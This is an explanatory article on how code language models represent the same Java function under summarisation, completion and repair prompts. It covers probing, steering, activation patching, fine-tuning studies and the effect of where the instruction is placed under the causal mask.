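# How the Task Changes What a Code Model Represents: The Same Source Code in Summarisation, Completion and Repair

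## What is a code model's internal representation, and how is it measured?

A code model is a language model that reads and writes source code. Some, such as Code Llama, had extra training on code; others are general-purpose models that handle code along with ordinary text. Programmers ask them to summarise a function, continue it, fix it, translate it or write tests for it, and the code in the prompt may be the same each time. While a model processes a prompt, it computes many intermediate vectors, which are its internal representation of the code. Interpretability researchers read and alter these vectors to find out what information they contain and how the model uses it.

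Researchers usually study one task at a time. According to *Using LLMs in Software Design* (2026), code generation, completion and bug fixing dominate the literature on language models in software engineering. Work on the internals of code models is narrower still, and has largely centred on whether code is correct, as Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*. An internal signal of correctness found while a model writes functions would be more useful if it also worked when the model reviews or repairs them, since a coding agent may do all three in a single run. Whether it does depends on how much the model's representation of the code changes with the task. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that a direction found inside a model for one task may not work reliably on another.

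### One function, three prompts

Here is a short Java function with a comment and a bug.

```java
// Returns the largest value in the array.
static int largest(int[] values) {
    int best = 0;
    for (int v : values) {
        if (v > best) {
            best = v;
        }
    }
    return best;
}
```

The bug is in the third line. Because `best` starts at 0, the function returns 0 for an array such as {-3, -1}, although 0 is not in the array. Starting from `values[0]` fixes it for any non-empty array.

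A prompt puts a task instruction above the function and leaves the function alone:

| Task | Task instruction | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Code summarisation | "Summarise the following code." | A sentence saying that the function returns the largest value, or 0 if no value is positive |
| Code completion | "Complete the following code." | Whatever plausibly comes next in the file, perhaps a matching `smallest` function |
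| Program repair | "Fix the bug in the following code." | The same function with `values[0]` in place of `0` |

The completion prompt is slightly odd because it includes the whole function, while programmers normally ask for a completion when the code breaks off. But if the function were cut short, any difference inside the model might come from the missing lines rather than the task. The code is therefore kept the same for every task, a design that *Inside Out* (Imani, Moshirpour and Ahmed, 2025) used to compare ten tasks.

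The comment has a different use in each prompt. A summary could just paraphrase it and miss the bug. For repair, it is the clearest statement of what the function should do. Completion doesn't require it. A model might well represent the comment, or the whole function, differently in the three cases, but that is a guess until someone measures it.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols. It turns each token into a vector, typically a list of a few thousand numbers, and then updates that vector at each layer. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026) numbers the layers from 0, the initial embedding, up to L. If the function above has 60 tokens, a model with 28 layers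 plus the embedding computes 60 × 29 = 1,740 hidden states for it, not counting those for the instruction.

Nearly all current code models are decoder-only transformers, which means that they process text from left to right and predict the next token. Each layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and each part adds its output to the state it receives. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez and colleagues write layer l as

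h′ = h(l−1) + Attn(h(l−1))

h(l) = h′ + MLP(h′)

The running sum goes by the name of the residual stream.

Attention moves information between token positions through many heads working in parallel. In a decoder-only model, each head computes, for every token, a weight for that token and each earlier one, then copies a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the current one. For example, at `best` in the last statement, a head might copy information from `int best = 0`. Because heads cannot use later tokens, the state at that `0` cannot contain information from the loop below it.

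The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the state by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to restore the original size. The intermediate numbers are the neurons. When researchers say that a task uses particular components, they usually mean particular heads or MLP neurons.

The last layer's state at the final position determines the probabilities for the next token. The model outputs a token, appends it to the text and repeats.

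Researchers studying "the representation of the function" therefore have to choose among many vectors. They can use the code-token states, at the positions of the source code, or the last-token state, at the end of the prompt. Imani and colleagues chose the last-token state because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the last state is the only one at each layer that the whole prompt can influence. Averaging over a span of tokens is also common.

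### Probes and the concept score

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input from a model's hidden states. Karmakar and Robbes (2023) describe the procedure in *INSPECT*, a suite of 15 such tests for code models. Researchers collect code snippets and label each one with the property of interest, such as the complexity of its control flow. They run the snippets through the model without changing its weights and save the hidden states. They then train a simple classifier on those states, usually a separate one for each layer, and test it on new snippets. The classifier has no access to the source text, so if it does well, the information it uses must be in the hidden states. Researchers usually choose a linear classifier because a more powerful one could infer the property from other information in the states.

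Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) built the concept activation vector (CAV) on this idea in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, originally for image classifiers. They trained a linear classifier to separate the model's states for images with a concept, such as stripes, from its states for images without it. The CAV is the vector at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the images with stripes. For code comments, the two sets can be source files with their original comments and the same files with the comments removed.

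For a hidden state e, the probability that the concept is present is

P_c(e) = sigmoid(w·e + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

Training supplies the weight vector w and the number b. P_c(e) is the concept score, and the CAV is w scaled to length 1.

A toy example with two-dimensional states shows the arithmetic. Suppose that training a comment probe gave w = (2, −1) and b = −1.

- With the summary instruction, the last-token state is (1.5, 0.5). Then w·e + b = 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and the concept score is sigmoid(1.5) ≈ 0.82.
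- With the completion instruction and the same function, the state is (1.0, 0.5). The sum is 0.5 and the score about 0.62.
- With the summary instruction but no comment in the function, the state is (0.4, 0.8). The sum is −1 and the score about 0.27.

In the invented numbers, the model responds to both the comment and the task. A gap like the one between 0.82 and 0.62 is harder to interpret, because the probe was trained to tell commented files from uncommented ones, not to compare tasks. Kim and colleagues point out that even two random sets of examples will produce a CAV, so they retrained theirs, typically 500 times, and kept only the concepts that gave consistent results.

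Probe results also depend heavily on where the probe reads. Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, studied the roles that variables play in programs. In the example function, `best` is a "most-wanted holder", a variable that keeps the best candidate so far. The researchers edited programs so that a variable lost its role, then checked whether a probe scored the original above the edited version. When the probe read the state at the variable's own name, it ranked the pair correctly 50 to 59 per cent of the time across five models, where guessing would give 50. When it read the state at the end of the same statement, it was correct 79 to 92 per cent of the time. In a statement like `best = v`, the name comes before the value, so at the name the model has not yet processed the part that settles the role. Probing only at the name would have led to the wrong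 conclusion that the models hardly represent roles.

### Changing a state to see what happens

Two kinds of intervention go further than reading. Steering adds a vector to a hidden state during a run:

h̃ = h + αv

where v is the direction and α sets the strength. The direction can be a CAV. It can also be the average difference between states for two kinds of input, which is how *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering* (2024) obtained it. That study edited programs until a model began to mispredict a type, subtracted the average last-token state for the failing versions from the average for the originals, and added the difference back at the last token to push the model towards the right type.

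In the toy example, steering can make the probe classify the uncommented function as commented. The function's score is 0.27, and raising it to 0.99 requires w·e + b ≈ 4.6. The sum has to rise by about 5.6, and each unit step along the CAV raises it by the length of w, √5 ≈ 2.24, so a step of 2.5 is enough. This moves the state from (0.4, 0.8) to about (2.64, −0.32) without changing the prompt.

Activation patching copies internal values from one run of a model into another. If M is some measure of the output, such as how strongly the model prefers one answer over another, the effect of a patch is M in the normal run minus M in the patched run. Abdelsalam and colleagues applied this to short Python functions in which a comment or a name contradicts the code, for example by using the word "odd" where the code tests for even numbers. They gave the consistent and contradictory versions the same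 number of tokens, so that every position in one matched a position in the other. They then copied hidden states across one at a time and recorded whether the model's answer shifted. When the task was to predict the function's output, the states that affected the answer were at the changed words in early layers, a few tokens later in middle layers, and near the end of the prompt in late layers. When the task was to write unit tests for the same functions, the pattern was similar, except that some of the information was also in the test code the model had already written. Part of that difference comes from the format, since a test puts more text between the function and the expected value.

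Researchers need interventions because a property can be present in a state without the model using it. A hidden state may hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that researchers have interpreted good probe accuracy in several ways, sometimes even as evidence of how a model does its task, which accuracy alone cannot support. A more direct check is to delete the property and see whether the output gets worse. In the toy example, removing the part of (1.5, 0.5) that lies along w leaves (0.5, 1.0), and after the same treatment every state scores 0.27, commented or not. If summaries then get worse, the model was probably using what the probe found, provided the deletion did not damage something else. If they stay the same, the question remains open because the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere, as Barez and colleagues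 point out.

Vasson and colleagues could read variable roles from models much more reliably than they could control them. Their probes identified roles with an average precision of 0.90, compared with 0.50 for an uninformative score. When they steered models along role directions during code generation, the roles in the output often changed, but the programs often broke. When they counted only the changes that left the program passing its tests, role directions had no clear overall advantage over random ones.

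Raw hidden states are hard to interpret because they pack many properties into overlapping directions (*Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025). A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers can then examine or steer these directions, called features, one by one.

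### Three things "a different representation" can mean

The claim that the same code activates different representations in different tasks may be about the code-token states. For example, the state at the `0` in `int best = 0;` might carry some sign of a suspicious starting value under the repair instruction but not under the summary instruction. Researchers can check by comparing the states at that token across the two prompts, layer by layer. A difference would mean that the model encodes the code itself differently depending on the task.

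A weaker claim is that the tasks differ in the states from which the model produces its answer. These are the last-token state, which predicts the first token of the answer, and then the state at each token the model writes. They are almost certain to differ, because a summary opens with an English word and a repair with Java, and the same weights acting on the same final state would give the same prediction for both. Finding that last-token states differ between tasks is therefore not very informative. A more useful question is whether they differ in the information they carry about the function, such as the comment or the bug, or only in what the model is about to write.

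The claim may instead mean that the model uses different components for each task, with some heads or neurons serving summarisation and others repair. Testing this requires patching or disabling components and measuring which task's performance drops, because comparing states cannot show which components each task uses. The same head could fetch the comment in summarisation and the faulty line in repair, so the states would differ even though both tasks used that head. The code-token states could also be identical across tasks while a different set of heads reads from them in each.

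How researchers measure a task's effect on these representations depends on whether the model got the task through fine-tuning or a prompt. Early code models such as CodeBERT learned general patterns from a large body of code, and developers then fine-tuned a copy for each task. Because the summarisation and repair copies have different weights, a researcher can give both the same code with no instruction and attribute any difference in the code-token states to fine-tuning. With a prompt, the weights stay the same and the text changes, so the researcher has to separate the effect of the task from the effect of the prompt's wording. One way is to check whether "Fix the bug in the following code" and "Repair this function" produce states that are closer to each other than either is to the states for a summary. A fine-tuned model might also lose information about comments if its training never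 rewarded keeping it, whereas a prompted model keeps the same weights and can be given a different task in the next prompt.

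## Does training a model for one task change what it retains about code?

Researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of a code model for each task mainly between about 2020 and 2023, when pretrained models could do little without fine-tuning. In code search, for example, the model must find the function that matches a description, and its score is the average of 1 divided by the rank at which the right function appears. *Towards Efficient Fine-tuning of Pre-trained Code Models* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that pretrained CodeBERT scored 0.001 and a fine-tuned copy scored 0.694.

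The first studies of how tasks affect a code model's representations therefore examined these fine-tuned copies. Most of the models had a few hundred million parameters or fewer, so the exact figures are now only of historical interest. The studies investigated whether a model loses information about code when its new task doesn't reward keeping it.

### Which properties survive fine-tuning

Troshin and Chirkova (2022), in *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Codes*, fine-tuned copies of PLBART, a 140-million-parameter model, for five tasks. Three were generative: translating Python into Java, writing Java from a description, and summarising Java. The other two were discriminative, meaning the model only chooses a label: whether two pieces of code do the same thing (clone detection) and whether a piece of code is faulty (defect prediction). They also trained the same architecture from scratch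 on each task, then probed every version for properties such as a token's place in the abstract syntax tree (AST, the tree a parser builds from the code), whether a variable is declared where the code uses it, and how values flow between variables.

The copies tuned for discriminative tasks lost the most information. The translation copy lost almost nothing, perhaps because both its input and output are code, and the summarisation and generation copies usually lost slightly more. Troshin and Chirkova suggest that the discriminative models relied on spurious features. For instance, a defect predictor could learn that short functions are rarely faulty, which requires no knowledge of syntax.

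Models trained from scratch usually did much worse than fine-tuned ones, and some barely beat simple baselines. Most of what a fine-tuned copy encoded about code therefore came from pretraining. *DeepCodeProbe* (Majdinasab, Nikanjam and Khomh, 2024) similarly found that small models built for clone detection, summarisation and comment generation learned some abstract syntax relevant to their tasks but only a limited part of the language's full syntax.

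Shi and colleagues measured the loss from fine-tuning for Python code search by probing UniXcoder, a 12-layer model, before and after the fine-tuning. The scores below are percentages (mean average precision for the semantic probe, accuracy for the others).

| Property | What the probe had to do | Random vectors | Pretrained | Tuned for code search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | Name the type of a token | 76.14 | 99.98 | 99.95 |
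| Syntactic | Match code to its syntax tree | 64.70 | 95.60 | 95.10 |
| Semantic | Find programs that solve the same problem | 46.10 | 73.25 | 71.55 |
| Structural | Predict cyclomatic complexity | 34.80 | 89.80 | 62.20 |

Cyclomatic complexity measures how much a program branches. It equals E − N + 2P, where E and N are the numbers of edges and nodes in the graph of possible execution paths and P is the number of separate parts, normally 1. The function `largest` from the previous section has a loop and an `if`, so its complexity is 3. Fine-tuning removed half of the pretrained model's advantage over random vectors on this property, but very little of its advantage on the other three. Shi and colleagues suggest that code search depends mainly on words, syntax and meaning, so information about branching would have been of little use to the model. They ran these probes only on a code-search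 model, so the table doesn't show whether a summarisation or completion model would lose the same information.

The lexical row is weaker evidence than it looks, because a probe can memorise that `while` is always a keyword. To measure this memorisation, Sharma, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Redundancy and Concept Analysis for Code-trained Language Models*, gave each distinct token an arbitrary label. A probe on CodeBERT still reached 77 per cent accuracy. When they removed tokens whose type is obvious, accuracy fell to 15 per cent on the arbitrary labels and from 99 to 86 per cent on the real ones. Shi and colleagues' near-perfect scores before and after fine-tuning may partly reflect the same kind of memorisation.

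### Where in the network the change occurs

A probe can only find a property that someone thought to test. To compare whole layers, Shi and colleagues used representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience. They ran 5,000 code snippets through the pretrained model and averaged the token states at each layer, which gave one vector v per snippet and layer. For every pair of snippets i and j they computed the cosine similarity

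A(i, j) = v(i)·v(j) / (‖v(i)‖ ‖v(j)‖)

They did the same with the fine-tuned model. The similarity of the two models at a layer is the Pearson correlation between their tables of A values.

Suppose the pretrained model gives similarities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.4 for the three pairs among three snippets. If a fine-tuned copy gives 0.8, 0.2 and 0.3, the correlation is 1, because every similarity has fallen by the same amount. If another copy gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the correlation is about −0.18. RSA ignores the individual coordinates, which is useful because fine-tuning can rotate the whole space without changing how snippets relate to each other.

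Shi and colleagues compared UniXcoder with copies tuned for code search, clone detection, summarisation, generation and line-level completion. For all five tasks, the correlation between the original and the tuned copy was above 0.8 in the bottom nine layers and at least 0.95 in the bottom five. The top two layers changed most. At the last layer, the correlation was 0.5 or lower for every task except completion, which resembles UniXcoder's pretraining task of predicting hidden tokens. This fits the probe results, since the information about branching was mostly in the last layers.

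They then tested whether the lower layers needed to change at all, by freezing them at their pretrained values and fine-tuning only the rest.

| Task (measure) | All layers trained | Bottom 5 frozen | Bottom 9 frozen | Bottom 11 frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation (BLEU) | 19.15 | 19.18 | 19.18 | 19.10 |
| Generation (BLEU) | 33.82 | 34.36 | 31.33 | 27.71 |
| Completion (edit similarity) | 51.92 | 51.66 | 51.13 | 49.49 |

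BLEU measures how many short word sequences the output shares with a reference answer, and edit similarity measures how few changes would turn one into the other. The summarisation model did as well when only its last layer could learn as when the whole network could, so the pretrained layers already supplied the information it needed about the code. Generation needed changes in lower layers, but its input is a description in English, so that row is weak evidence of how a model represents code it has been given.

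### Finer measurements find more loss

RSA as Shi and colleagues used it averages over all the tokens in a snippet, so it can miss a change at a single token. The state at the faulty `0` in `largest` could change a lot while the average over 60 tokens hardly moved.

Anand, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn*, looked at pairs of tokens instead. Among other things, they tested whether a keyword and an identifier, such as a variable name, are "siblings", meaning they sit directly under the same node of the AST. They used DirectProbe, which sorts the vectors for labelled pairs into clusters that each contain a single label, then checks whether new pairs fall into a cluster with the right label. It does not train a classifier. Two of their models, a copy of CodeT5 tuned for summarisation and CodeRL, have a natural pretrained counterpart. CodeRL is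 a larger CodeT5 that its developers tuned for code generation with feedback from test cases. Each cell gives the accuracy on siblings, then on non-siblings, in per cent.

| Fine-tuned for | Layer | Pretrained | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 5 of 12 | 81 / 76 | 72 / 69 |
| Summarisation | 12 of 12 | 86 / 80 | 75 / 66 |
| Generation | 12 of 24 | 78 / 74 | 80 / 75 |
| Generation | 24 of 24 | 79 / 72 | 78 / 67 |

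The test set had only about 300 pairs of each kind, so gaps of a few points could be chance. Most of the gaps in the generation results are that small, but the summarisation losses at the last layer are too large to explain this way. The summarisation copy also encoded data flow less well. At the last layer, its accuracy for variables computed from other variables was 81 per cent, against 90 for the pretrained model.

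These results agree with Troshin and Chirkova's finding that fine-tuning tends to weaken what a model encodes about code. They fit less well with the stable lower layers that Shi and colleagues found, because the summarisation copy had already lost accuracy at layer 5. Differences between the models may be part of the reason. But both findings can also be true, since relations between particular tokens could weaken while whole snippets kept their positions relative to each other.

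Anand and colleagues also dispute the use of linear probes. DirectProbe usually needed more clusters than there were labels, which they take as evidence that the models encode code relations non-linearly. If so, a linear probe could misrepresent what a model encodes. Troshin and Chirkova had repeated their experiments with a small non-linear network and got similar results, except on data flow, where the non-linear probe did much better. The objection therefore has some merit for data flow, but the finding about fine-tuning holds under both methods.

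A model can get better at summarising code while retaining less about it. Anand and colleagues point to earlier work in which summarisation models relied on function and variable names rather than on the program's logic. A model can produce a plausible summary from the name `largest` alone, but that summary would miss the bug.

### Lost, or only reorganised?

Fine-tuning can also make code properties easier to find, if they are useful for the task. Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, sorted CodeBERT's last-layer token states into 350 clusters and counted a cluster as matching a syntactic category if at least 90 per cent of its tokens belonged to that category. They repeated this after fine-tuning the model on three tasks.

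| Version of CodeBERT | Clusters with a match | Categories found | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 328 | 36 | 0.719 |
| Tuned to label AST nodes | 341 | 55 | 0.869 |
| Tuned to detect compile errors | 306 | 25 | 0.611 |
| Tuned to identify the programming language | 295 | 21 | 0.485 |

The overall score works out as the average of the share of clusters with a match and the share of possible categories found. For language identification, the researchers used categories from six languages, which raised the possible categories from 72 to about 165 and lowered the score. With 72 categories, the score would be about 0.57, still the lowest of the four.

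Training on syntax raised the model's syntax score, while training only to classify whole programs lowered the scores of the other models. This matches Troshin and Chirkova's contrast between kinds of task and suggests that the contrast arose because their probes tested properties that clone detection and defect prediction don't directly reward. Still, a lower score doesn't prove that a model lost syntactic information. The clustering method groups states by their largest differences, which after training on language identification may well be differences between languages. The syntax could remain in smaller differences that a probe would pick up.

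The 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues is easy to misread in a similar way. It reports that more than 95 per cent of neurons are redundant for a given task. "Neuron" here means one coordinate of a hidden state, not an intermediate number in the MLP, and a 12-layer model has 9,984 of them for each token (768 at each of 13 levels, counting the embedding). The researchers trained probes to predict a task's labels from all 9,984 numbers, then removed as many as they could. For CodeBERT tuned on clone detection, nine numbers gave an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.799, compared with 0.805 for the full set.

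They removed the coordinates from the probe's input, however, and left the model intact. The result therefore shows that a few coordinates are enough to read off a yes-or-no answer, but the model may need the others to work that answer out. Fine-tuning does not seem to be the reason a few are enough. In a token-labelling task without fine-tuning, 409 coordinates of CodeBERT gave 87.0 per cent accuracy, against 88.6 for all of them. The code-search results are weak evidence either way, because the probes using every coordinate scored only 47 to 54 per cent on a choice between two labels.

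The same study compared neighbouring layers with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a relative of RSA. CKA starts from the dot products between the vectors of all pairs of inputs, after subtracting the average vector. If K and L are the resulting tables for two layers or two models, then in its simplest form

CKA = Σ K(i, j) L(i, j) / √(Σ K(i, j)² × Σ L(i, j)²)

where each sum runs over all pairs. A value of 1 means that the two sets of vectors have the same shape, apart from rotation and overall scale. In CodeBERT, neighbouring layers were highly dissimilar after fine-tuning for clone detection but quite similar after fine-tuning for defect detection. That sounds like a deeper reorganisation than Shi and colleagues found. But for CodeBERT these comparisons used the state of a special first token, which fine-tuning turns into a summary of the whole input, and Shi and colleagues averaged over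 every token. Fine-tuning could easily change the summary token much more than the code around it.

### One model for every task

Developers now mostly use a single model for all these tasks. Instruction tuning makes this possible by training a model on many tasks at once, with a written instruction for each. Zhao's doctoral thesis at Edinburgh, *A Unified Framework for Decomposing Neural Representations and Analyzing Specialization* (2025), compares one instruction-tuned model with specialist models that were each trained on a single task. It uses CKA at every layer and covers more than 60 language tasks. Where the general model's states resemble a specialist's, the general model has presumably learned to represent that task in a similar way.

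Zhao divides the network into three parts. The early "shared" layers encode general-purpose information, the middle "transition" layers quickly build up task-specific information, and the later "refinement" layers adapt the representation to producing the answer. As in the older code models, the early layers depend least on the task. A researcher who examined only the last two layers would miss where the task-specific part begins. The thesis covers natural-language tasks, each with its own texts, so a difference between tasks could come partly from what the texts were about. Imani and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the code the same.

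Some earlier findings don't apply to a model like this. It may have lost some of its base model's knowledge of code during instruction tuning, but that loss is in the weights, so it is the same for every task a user requests and can't explain a difference between summarising a function and repairing it. Troshin and Chirkova's ranking of tasks doesn't apply either, because asking a model whether a function is faulty doesn't erase its knowledge of syntax.

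The lessons about measurement do carry over. Task effects vary with depth, so researchers need to compare every layer. They also vary by property. Training for code search barely changed what the model retained about syntax but halved its advantage on branching, so no single probe can describe the whole representation. Averaging over tokens can hide a change at the token that matters. Good summaries are also weak evidence that a model has represented the program's logic.

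None of the older studies fine-tuned a model for program repair. Anand and colleagues stripped comments from the code before probing, as did Troshin and Chirkova for most of their tests, so neither study can show whether a summarisation model keeps more information about comments than other models do.

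## Where in a prompt can the instruction change how the code is represented?

A prompt does not change the model's weights, so the task can affect the hidden states of the code tokens only through attention. In a decoder-only model, tokens cannot attend to later tokens, so an instruction can change how the code is represented only if it comes before the code. If the code comes first, its hidden states at every layer are identical for summarisation, completion and repair.

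### Why later text cannot change earlier states

Let h(i, l) be the hidden state at position i after layer l. If two prompts have the same first n tokens, then h(i, l) is the same in both for every position i up to n and every layer l. The proof goes layer by layer.

The embedding at layer 0 depends only on the token and, in some models, on its position number. Both are the same in the two prompts.

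Now suppose that the states after layer l − 1 match at positions 1 to n. An attention head multiplies each state by three fixed matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. The weight that position i gives to position j is

a(i, j) = exp(q(i)·k(j) / √d) / Σ exp(q(i)·k(m) / √d), with the sum over m = 1, …, i

where d is the length of the query. The head's output at position i is the sum of a(i, j) v(j) over j = 1, …, i, times another fixed matrix. Both sums stop at i, a restriction known as the causal mask. If i is at most n, the sums therefore involve only states that match, and the outputs match too. The MLP and the rescaling steps work on each position separately, so h(i, l) is also the same in both prompts. Repeating the step covers every layer.

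In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) write this constraint as h(t) = f(x(1), …, x(t)), where x(1) to x(t) are the tokens up to position t. The constraint holds for any model that works strictly from left to right, including ones that don't use attention.

If "Summarise the code above." or "Fix the bug in the code above." follows the 60-token function `largest`, the two prompts share their first 60 tokens, so in a model with 28 layers all 1,740 code-token states are the same. The state at the `0` in `int best = 0;` may carry some sign of a bug, because the comment above it mentions the largest value in the array, but that sign is identical under both instructions. The prompts and their states first differ at "Summarise" and "Fix".

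When the instruction comes first, the 60 embeddings still don't depend on the task in most current models, because those models handle position inside the attention step. The other 60 × 28 = 1,680 states can depend on it. For example, an attention head at the `0` could now copy information from the word "bug".

Because the constraint is exact, researchers can also use it to check their software. If code-token states differ between two code-first prompts by more than rounding error, something has gone wrong. For example, the tokeniser may have merged the end of the code with the start of the instruction.

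The constraint doesn't apply to code that the model writes in its answer. A repair usually repeats most of the function, and this new copy comes after the instruction, so its states can depend on the task whether the instruction came before or after the original code. Users can get a similar effect by pasting the whole prompt twice, which lets every token in the second copy attend to the full text of the first. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports 47 wins and no losses in 70 tests. *PARTREP* (2026) kept most of the gain by repeating only the least predictable tokens.

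### Being able to use the instruction is not the same as using it

The causal mask can make a model's answers much worse. Ok and Lee gave 21 decoder-only models multiple-choice questions about short passages. Average accuracy was 69.26 per cent when the passage came before the question and options, but only 54.54 per cent when it came last, where the option tokens cannot attend to it. Blocking that attention in the passage-first order lowered accuracy to 42.46 per cent. Patching option states from the passage-first order into the passage-last order raised accuracy by 6.0 points.

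Putting the instruction before the code does not necessarily work better. In a further test, Ok and Lee's models found answers in a passage more reliably when the question came after it, even though the question can affect how the passage is represented only when it comes first. An earlier instruction might likewise have little effect on how the code is represented.

In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) tested this directly for single words. They trained probes on 16 models to read properties such as a word's last letter. In their main runs, placing a question before the word made the last letter easier to read from the word's own tokens in all 16 models. But this may not be an effect of the task, because in a follow-up test, changing the text before the word from "The word" to "In the word" raised accuracy by 2 to 5 percentage points, and a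 question gave no measurable further gain.

The question had a large effect at the final position, where the model produces its answer. For the last letter, about 70 per cent of this effect depended on asking for that specific property, while asking about a different property of the word's letters accounted for only 8 per cent.

A word's spelling is an easy case for a fixed representation because most of the information is already in the embedding. Whether a line contains a bug depends on the rest of the function, so an instruction may have more influence there. A study of code still needs the same control. To count as an effect of the task, the change that "Fix the bug in the following code" produces in the code-token states has to be larger than, or different from, the change produced by a neutral opening such as "Here is a Java function".

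### System prompts, conversations and other layouts

Chat models usually receive a system prompt, written by the developer, before the user's message. A task instruction there can change the states of any code that follows. Moving an instruction into the system prompt often changes both its role and its position, so a comparison has to separate the two. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) does this by putting a paragraph of advice in the system prompt, at the start of the user's message, or near its end. The first two placements differ only in role, and the last two differ only in position.

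A chat template also adds marker tokens around each message. The markers that open the model's turn come after everything the user wrote, so the last-token state normally belongs to a marker, not to the last token of the code or the instruction. This marker is the same for every task, but its state can differ between tasks.

In a longer conversation, the model may reuse states that it computed for the code during an earlier task. Suppose a user writes "Summarise the following code", pastes `largest`, reads the summary and then writes "Now fix the bug". The function's states can reflect the summary instruction but not the repair request, which comes after the code. The same is true when a coding agent opens a file once and then works through several tasks, unless it reads the file again. Any text before the code can affect the code's states, including other code from the same file.

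Code editors often use fill-in-the-middle prompts, which contain the code before a gap and the code after it, separated by special markers. The model writes the missing part at the end. A token's state can depend only on what comes earlier in the prompt, whatever the order in the file. If the gap in `largest` is the statement `best = v;` and the prompt starts with the code before the gap, the state at the `0` cannot depend on `return best;`. It can if the prompt starts with the code after the gap, as some do. The markers serve as the instruction, and one normally stands before all the code, so every code token's state can differ from its state in an ordinary prompt. Comparing such a prompt with a summary prompt would therefore change the markers, often the order of the code, and the code itself.

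The proof fails for a bidirectional encoder such as CodeBERT. Its attention sums run over all positions, so after one layer each state can depend on later text. An instruction could therefore change the code-token states whether it comes before or after the code. Developers normally specified CodeBERT's task through fine-tuning rather than an instruction, but the argument still matters when the input pairs a function with other text, such as a search query. In an encoder-decoder model such as PLBART, an instruction can change the encoder's code states only if it is part of the encoder's input.

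Ok and Lee's results fit this account. The gap between their two orders was 14.72 points for decoder-only models, 2.30 for Flan-T5, an encoder-decoder model, and 0.02 for BERT-type encoders. The encoder result is weaker evidence, because a model scoring near chance would also score the same in both orders. FalconMamba, which processes text from left to right without attention, had a gap of 18.5 points.

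### What each layout allows a study to claim

| Layout | Can the task change the code-token states? |
|---|---|
| Code, then instruction | No, at any layer |
| Instruction or system prompt, then code | Yes, at every layer after the embedding |
| New request later in a conversation | No, unless the code appears again |
| Fill-in-the-middle | Yes, through a marker before the code |
| Bidirectional encoder | Yes, wherever the instruction stands |

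When the code comes before the instruction, a study can show that later tokens extract different information from the code for different tasks, or that the model uses different heads to extract it, but not that the model encodes the code itself differently. This order can be useful because it rules out changed code-token states as the reason when the last-token state carries more information about a comment under one instruction than under another.

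When the instruction comes first, the same finding has at least two possible explanations. The code-token states may have changed, or the last token may have drawn different information from unchanged code-token states. Imani and colleagues used only the last-token state, which cannot distinguish between these explanations. To do so, researchers also have to compare the code-token states and control for the shift in position, for example by using instructions of equal length.

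Researchers should also report which token's state they read. In *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens* (2026), estimates of a noun's concreteness were read from the last token's state. They had a correlation of about 0.98 with human ratings when the noun was the last word, but about 0.80 when several words followed it. A code-first prompt puts the instruction between the function and the last token, so a property of the code could be harder to read there for reasons unrelated to the task.

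The best place to read a model's representation of code may be a token after the code. *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (2024) found that the token just after a text, such as the colon in "Label:", encoded the text better than either a token of the text or the label that followed. Two studies of the same model could therefore get different results only because one read the closing brace of a function and the other read the next token.

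### How an instruction reaches the answer

In an instruction-first prompt, the model seems to compress the instruction before it reaches the material it has to work on. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo-2 models the same word with different instructions, such as to state an adjective's comparative form or its antonym. They saved the states at the instruction's final punctuation mark and patched them into a run without the instruction, which contained only a filler token and the word. This moved the correct answer up the model's ranking of possible next tokens.

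They call these states instruction vectors. A linear probe identified the model's task from these vectors with over 98 per cent accuracy across many rewordings of the instruction, so the vectors reflect more than its exact phrasing. As proved above, they cannot depend on anything that follows, so the instruction "Fix the bug in the following code." produces the same vectors whichever function comes next.

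Patching two layers together often had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Testing one layer at a time could therefore underestimate how much the model relies on an instruction vector. Bigoulaeva and colleagues also traced the strongest attention links in the 1-billion-parameter models and found that different tasks used nearly the same heads in the earliest layers but different ones later. This suggests that the instruction vector selects the later processing. But the tasks needed only very short answers, and the experiments don't show whether the vector acts by changing the word's states or by reaching the final token directly.

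Function vectors are a related way to capture a task, taken from the end of the prompt. Researchers average each attention head's output at the final token over many prompts for one task. They then insert each average into a run with an uninformative prompt and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises. The sum of the averages for the most effective heads is the function vector:

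v(task) = Σ ā(head, task), with the sum over the selected heads

Adding this vector to the hidden state can make the model perform the task even when the prompt doesn't specify it. The method originally used prompts with worked examples, such as "Japan: Tokyo, Chile: Santiago". *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) extended it to written instructions, such as "Map a country to its capital city". In the best models, the vectors from instructions raised accuracy on prompts with neither instructions nor examples from below 20 per cent to above 50 per cent.

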